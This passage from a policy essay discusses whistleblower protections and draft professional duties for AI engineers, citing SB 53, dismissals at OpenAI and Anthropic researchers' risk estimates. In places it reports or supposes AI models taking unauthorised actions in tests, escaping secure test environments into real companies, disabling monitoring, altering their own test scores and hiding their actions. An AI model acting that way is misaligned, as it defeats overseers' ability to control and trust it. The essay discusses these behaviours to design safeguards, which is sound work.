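California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some AI engineers protection that doesn't depend on a professional code. At companies that develop the largest AI models, it covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Ruth would probably qualify, but a colleague who works on billing and happens to see her results probably would not.

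The company may not punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets a lower bar for "catastrophic" than many writers on AI do. The risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

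The second ground may be easier for Ruth to use. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the 10-point limit is in that framework, releasing the model may break the law, and she doesn't have to prove that 17.5 points on a planning exercise could lead to 50 deaths. If the limit is only in an internal policy, she has to rely on the ground of danger instead. This gives her company a reason to keep precise limits out of its published framework, and regulators should watch for that.

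The law protects an employee's disclosure only if she makes it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, and not if she makes it to a newspaper, a professional society or an outside safety group. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

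If the company dismisses her, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her because employers rarely write down that they are punishing somebody for speaking up. She can also recover her lawyers' fees if she wins.

An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers nearly all employees. It protects those who tell a government agency, or someone in the company with authority over them, about what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. It also protects those who refuse to take part in a breach. It does not cover the many dangerous decisions about AI that break no law.

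European law gives engineers a wider choice of whom to tell. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors as well as employees, to breaches of the Act. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for example when the public is in imminent danger.

All these laws help an engineer mainly after she has been dismissed. If she is on a work visa, she may have to leave the country long before a court hears her case. A few months' rent from the society could help her more than a strong legal claim that takes three years to resolve.

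### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

At the start of October 2026, reports appeared that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that some of the allegedly shared material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not specify what the researchers had shared.

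The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitment to keep its models open to monitoring. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) likewise describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators.

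Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it something he should have withheld, and a company can enforce a sound rule about sensitive information more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Anyone deciding between the accounts would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff.

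The existing codes would settle very little of this dispute. The researchers' defence is that sharing the information was part of their work. Whether it was depends on what OpenAI had authorised, which can't be determined from ACM's confidentiality rule. ACM could decline the case because OpenAI has the more substantial interest in it, and IEEE does not take reports about employers. Neither society could order OpenAI to rehire anyone.

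SB 53 might not help the researchers either. Their work may well make them covered employees, but the law does not list METR as a recipient of protected disclosures, even though OpenAI invited it in. They would have a better claim if they had also warned a manager about a serious danger and could show that the warning contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information. A legislature could close part of this gap by adding company-appointed evaluators to the list of recipients.

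A binding code could have made the rule on evaluators clear in advance. For example:

> An engineer may give an evaluator appointed by the employer any information needed to judge the system's safety, after removing secrets not needed for that purpose. The employer may not punish an engineer for doing so.

Under this rule, the dispute would be about whether METR needed what Korbak sent and whether Balesni had removed enough. Those are hard questions, but a tribunal could answer them by reading the messages, without making the messages public. "Breach of trust" is much harder for an outsider to check. The rule would also have bound anyone who took over the researchers' work with METR, so OpenAI could not have replaced them with someone free to be less candid.

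The same code could have led to a ruling against the researchers. If they had sent METR commercial secrets that had no bearing on safety, a fair tribunal would have upheld OpenAI's complaint. Since Balesni's work involved other companies rather than an evaluator OpenAI had appointed, the rule as worded might not have covered him. Drafters would have to decide whether engineers may share safety information with competitors, and who approves it.

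A finding in the researchers' favour would not have returned them to their jobs unless a law or their contracts gave it that effect. It could still have helped them with their next employer, and it might have reassured their former colleagues. The three wrote that they feared the company's handling of the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. If OpenAI was right about the breach, it also stood to gain from an independent finding, because its remaining staff would have had less reason to think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired.

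## Writing duties for catastrophic risk

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a post on X that accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and thought neither company was acting responsibly. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), stayed but publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Axios published both statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). PBS also covered the resignation in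 *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and CBS News covered the estimate in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low", but according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*, he worries about future systems that improve themselves beyond human control. He may not belong to any engineering society, but his position is a good test of the paramountcy clause because it raises the question of whether someone who believes this can keep working at an AI company and still put public safety first.

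### Whether staying breaks the duty

Hubinger arguably breaks it. A 10 percent chance over ten years is about 1 percent a year, some 10,000 times the one-in-a-million limit in the earlier example of a product that was safe enough to ship, and that limit was for killing one person. No engineer could approve a bridge with those odds. In the case of the dangerous building site, NSPE's ethics board held that the engineer should have insisted on safety or refused to continue. Hubinger says his company has no plan yet for the main danger, but he continues his work. The people at risk have not agreed to it and could do little to protect themselves.

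He has clearly met one duty, because engineering codes require members to disclose dangers and he has disclosed this one publicly. The remaining question is whether he may continue working.

An engineer who refuses to approve a bridge can stop people from driving over it, but if Hubinger resigned, nearly all of the 10 percent risk would remain because it covers every company's AI. His job is also to reduce that risk. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, made this case at length before joining Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he accepts that the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He argues that employees by default strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so working for a harmful company usually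 does harm. But he thinks a person's own work can do enough good to outweigh that harm, for example by revealing dangerous behaviour in the newest models. He names Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seems justified to him.

Carlsmith is open about how much of this is intuition. He distrusts any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. He also thinks the only viable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else would build it anyway, and that a wiser and better-coordinated world would not let any company try.

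### How much good one person has to do

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company with 5,000 staff adds 2 percentage points to a total risk of 10 percent, mainly by speeding up the race. One senior researcher accounts for a thousandth of that effect, including the trust his name brings the company. He therefore adds 0.002 points. To make up for this, his safety work has to remove at least as much from the total, which means cutting the risk by

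(2 × 1/1,000) / 10 = 1/5,000.

In other words, he has to lower it from 10 percent to 9.998 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other people and companies.

| Person's share of the company's effect | Company adds 0.5 points | Company adds 2 points | Company adds 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5,000 (average employee) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1/1,000 (senior researcher) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
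| 1/100 (senior executive) | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 200 |

Nobody could measure a change of one part in 5,000, so the researcher can't know whether he has met these seemingly easy targets or done the opposite. With eight billion people alive, an error of that size in either direction comes to 160,000 deaths on average.

For the company as a whole to do no harm, its employees must together cut the total risk by a fifth. Those who work on making the model more capable will contribute little to that. If only 500 of the 5,000 employees work on safety, each of them must cut the risk by one part in 2,500, which is ten times the average employee's target. A safety researcher can therefore be right to stay at the company even if it would be better for the company to close.

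The argument that someone else would do the researcher's job if he left helps his case only if his safety work is harder to replace than the rest. A replacement who did nine tenths of everything he did, good and bad, would shrink both sides of the comparison equally and leave the answer unchanged. If the replacement did nine tenths of the harm but six tenths of the good, the target would fall from one part in 5,000 to one in 20,000.

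He should also compare staying with the best thing he could do elsewhere. If he could cut the risk by one part in 10,000 from outside, his work inside would have to cut it by three parts in 10,000 instead of two. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so leaving can get attention. But Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the warning became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it, and his backing had that effect partly because he still ran the alignment team.

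### Evidence that would help decide

Nobody can measure the effect on the risk itself, so the evidence has to come from what companies do. The case for staying would be stronger if safety staff could list decisions they changed at real cost to the company, such as a delayed release or a cancelled training run. The record so far is mixed. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated models that had taken unauthorised actions during tests. But OpenAI said that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. It would help to know whether the pauses lasted longer than bad publicity alone would have required.

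Another test is who uses the safety research. It probably lowers the total risk if rival companies adopt it, but may raise that risk if it mostly helps one company release its next model sooner.

People who stay could also write down in advance what would make them leave. Otherwise they could justify staying after almost any event, since a worse danger makes the safety work seem more necessary. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would. In an interview quoted in a comment under his essay, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if a model could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, he would ask what a pause could achieve politically, and he did not think he could name in advance a test result that would settle whether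 to stop. That is a reasonable view of politics, but it makes it very hard for outsiders to tell a principled decision to stay from an excuse.

On this evidence, a disciplinary body could not find against Hubinger, and a rule that let it do so because of his estimate would be unwise. If a code forbade engineers to work on anything they thought had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, he could be punished for stating his estimate, while a colleague who believed the same and kept quiet would be spared. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers already choose sensible-sounding words for the press while expressing fear in private. Such a rule would give them another reason to do this. Duties about catastrophic risk should therefore apply to what engineers do and leave them free to say how worried they are.

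### Where ordinary codes fail

The threshold reading of the paramountcy clause requires a risk threshold, but AI researchers disagree too widely about the size of the risk for any threshold to work. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 researchers, between 37.8 and 51.4 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). One competent engineer could conclude from test results that a project was thousands of times too dangerous, while another saw no problem in the same results. A tribunal that asked expert witnesses for the profession's standard of care would hear both views.

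Engineers in older fields settled many such disagreements by studying things that had collapsed or exploded. Nobody can learn from human extinction in that way, and the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If a company has released 30 models without a catastrophe, its record is still consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a nearly 10 percent chance of catastrophe per release. To show from experience alone that the chance was below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 safe releases, and the next model would have to resemble the earlier ones. ACM's principle 2.5 allows the release of systems with unpredictable risks if people keep reassessing them, which would be impossible after extinction.

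Dividing the risk among the people who cause it gives absurd results. In the invented company, the average employee adds four in a million to the chance of extinction over ten years, or 0.4 in a million each year. That is below the one-in-a-million limit, so all 5,000 employees pass, although their combined risk is 2,000 times the limit. If the limit counted expected deaths instead, each employee would be responsible for 32,000 over ten years, and nobody could work there. It makes more sense to set a limit for each release or training run and name a person who answers for it.

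The work is also mostly lawful, so anyone filing a complaint would have little to cite. Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. However well founded that fear was, a disciplinary body could not act on it until somebody had cut corners.

### Codes for chemists and biologists

Chemists and biologists also do mostly lawful work that others could turn into weapons, and both have international guidelines for it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the treaty banning those weapons, brought together experts from 24 countries in 2015 to write *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* for chemists. Most of the nine elements are general, such as using chemistry to benefit humankind, but one is a duty to report any misuse of chemicals, knowledge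 or equipment to the relevant authorities. Another makes supervisors responsible for ensuring that the people under them do not use chemicals for harmful purposes. The guidelines apply to anyone trained in chemistry and anyone who handles chemicals, whatever their job title.

Biologists have their own version, the Tianjin guidelines of 2021. Tianjin University developed them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and scientists from 21 countries discussed them. Zhang (2021) sent the text to the United Nations in *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*. Under the ten principles, scientists should consider security at every stage of research, take regular ethics training and weigh the benefits of publishing against the risks. Nearly all the provisions are things people "should" do or are "encouraged" to do, and none creates a duty to report a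 colleague's misuse. The guidelines focus on deliberate misuse, though they acknowledge that unintentional harm is equally important. That focus limits their value as a model for AI, because Hubinger mainly fears a system that escapes control without anyone intending it.

The chemists' guidelines have spread further. OPCW intends them as material for other codes, and two large international bodies, one for chemists and one for the chemical industry, have endorsed them. Thirty scientists from 18 countries used them in 2016 to draft a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, as OPCW (2016) reported. Six years later, a trade association representing more than 1,300 chemical distributors endorsed the guidelines, according to OPCW (2022).

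The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of more than 140 science academies, endorsed the Tianjin guidelines, but the member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) did not jointly endorse them. China and Pakistan (2022) backed the guidelines in a working paper before the treaty's Ninth Review Conference that year. CGTN (2022) reported that China's foreign ministry said afterwards that they had received wide support. That was not enough, because the conference needed consensus and could not agree on a final declaration. The decisions in the conference's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) do not mention the guidelines or any other code of conduct. The conference did set up a working group to strengthen the treaty and urged it to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025. The group was still meeting in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session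 of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

Supporters of the Tianjin guidelines, writing for the InterAcademy Partnership before the conference, attributed the success of the chemists' guidelines partly to OPCW's backing. This is plausible, but by success they mostly mean that professional bodies adopted the guidelines and used them in training. There seems to be no study of whether either set of guidelines changed what scientists do. OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines Brochure* (2025) notes that the world's declared chemical weapons stockpiles had all been destroyed by 2023. The Hague guidelines can explain very little of that, since their 2015 text already described the destruction as close to completion.

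The best evidence on biologists' habits suggests that a shared sense of responsibility achieves little by itself. Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, surveyed 127 life scientists at an American university in early 2022, a few months after the Tianjin guidelines appeared. Of those asked about deliberate misuse, 82 percent at least slightly agreed that considering it was unofficially their responsibility, but only 2 of 31 considered it as often as they thought a typical scientist in their field should. For laboratory accidents, the figure was 7 of 25. Training may explain part of the difference between the two, since 70 percent had attended a course on accidents and 13 percent one on misuse. The groups were small, most respondents worked with low-risk organisms, and the survey did not cover the guidelines, so it cannot show whether the guidelines failed.

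Guidelines also need someone to publicise them and check that people follow them. *Navigating biosafety concerns within COVID-19 do-it-yourself (DIY) science*, an interview study of a community of amateur and professional scientists, found that the guidelines had helped its organisers exclude some projects. But members of its biosafety board doubted that people knew the guidelines existed, and one said nobody had checked whether people followed them.

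### Five draft duties

Here are five duties for AI engineers that a tribunal could enforce from documents:

1. I will not sign off the release of a model whose test results exceed a safety limit that my employer or a regulator has published. The strictest limit in force since training began is the one that counts.
2. Before I start a large training run, I will file with an independent reviewer the results that would make me stop it. If they occur, I will stop it.
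3. If a model I work on gets around a security control or acts outside its test environment without permission, I will report it to the named public authority within 72 hours, even if it did no damage.
4. I will not give a regulator, an investor or the public a lower estimate of catastrophic risk than I give my colleagues.
5. I will not decide whether a model is safe to train or release while I hold shares, or a right to shares, in the company that made it.

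The first duty would stop Ruth's manager even if the company had raised its limit from 10 points to 20 the week before. This matters because companies do revise their commitments. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay on Anthropic, alleges that its leaders broke or quietly weakened several safety promises. The duty would work whether or not that allegation is fair. But a company could publish a very loose limit, or none, so the code should forbid signing where no limit exists, and a regulator should be able to set a stricter limit. "Release" should include giving the model access to the company's own network, because otherwise the duty would not cover dangerous research that never reaches a customer.

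A stricter version would require proof that the model is under the limit. Suppose a model's true effect is 5 points. To have an 80 percent chance of showing with 95 percent confidence that the effect is below the 10-point limit, Ruth would need about 860 volunteers in each group instead of 40. That is expensive, but the cost is small for a company deciding whether to release a model that might help people make biological weapons.

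Karnofsky's objection applies to the second duty, because engineers may not know in advance which result should stop them. But they could list events, such as the model disabling its monitoring or altering its own test scores, instead of naming a level of ability. They should be able to change the list during the run if the reviewer accepts their reasons. An engineer could still file conditions that will never occur, so the reviewer should publish the lists afterwards so people can compare companies. The duty's early timing helps. Greene and colleagues' participants rated the burden of dealing with dangerous information at 2.4 out of 5 while designing a study and 3.3 while writing it up. An AI company will likewise find it easier to change a plan than to abandon a finished model.

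The third duty extends the chemists' rule on reporting misuse to accidents. Of the five duties, only this one would give engineers something like the record of past failures they lack. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, said models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of secure tests and into real companies. A few dozen detailed reports of such events would show which controls fail most often. The authority should acknowledge every report and say what it did in response, to avoid the lack of follow-up that the biosafety board member described. Reports of small failures will not show how likely extinction is, and they will not include models that hide their actions.

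Hubinger would not breach the fourth duty, because he gave the public his own figure, but the executives Coxon described might. Nolan points out that both companies will have to disclose their risks to investors before they sell shares to the public, and a tribunal could compare those disclosures with internal messages. The duty does not establish whether 10 percent is right. It might also lead people to stop writing down their estimates, so anyone who approves a large training run should have to file one each year. Legislators would then know what the builders believe and could decide whether to allow the work, a decision Florman thought belonged to them.

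The fifth duty would be unpopular. Carlsmith decided to accept equity for the time being, partly to donate and partly for his own security, though he acknowledges that it could bias his judgement. A reader had objected that someone who evaluates a model's safety should not lose huge sums if they find it unsafe. An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected their own decisions, and another reader pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them. One commenter thought an employee with shares might be more persuasive inside the company, since colleagues could see that caution would cost everyone money. That is a reason to let most staff keep their shares, while the few who make the decision can take the same value in cash. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, but few people would do that, so a code shouldn't depend on it.

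The table shows how the duties would apply to three of the failures. All five duties can restrict lawful work if the people concerned have accepted the code or are legally required to.

| Duty | No agreed threshold | No past failures | Many people contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published limit | Uses the company's or regulator's, which may be too loose | The limit is still partly a guess | The person who signs is responsible |
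| Results that stop training | Set for each run in advance | Requires a prediction, which may miss the real danger | The person who starts the run is responsible |
| Reporting within 72 hours | Needs none | Builds a record of near misses | Everyone who knows must report |
| Honest estimates | Shows how far people disagree | No help | Each person answers for his or her own statements |
| No shares | Needs none | No help | Covers only those who decide |

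None of these five duties would have resolved Coxon's complaint, which is about the race to build superintelligence. A company could obey them all and still build it as fast as its tests allowed. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. According to Nolan, Marks said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

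A conditional promise might suit people in that position. Engineers could promise to stop work on the largest training runs once 90% of the people doing that work at the leading companies had promised the same. A trustee would keep the names secret until then, so nobody would lose a job for signing early. Carlsmith argues that stopping alone makes little sense when some developers intend to continue whatever others do. If those developers did continue, the promise would never take effect and the signatories would have given up nothing. But the promise would have to include engineers in every country with a leading company, and AI systems may soon be able to do much of the work of those who stopped. Some signatories would also break a promise that had required no sacrifice to make. A treaty would be harder to break, and chemists had one for 22 years before they had the Hague guidelines.
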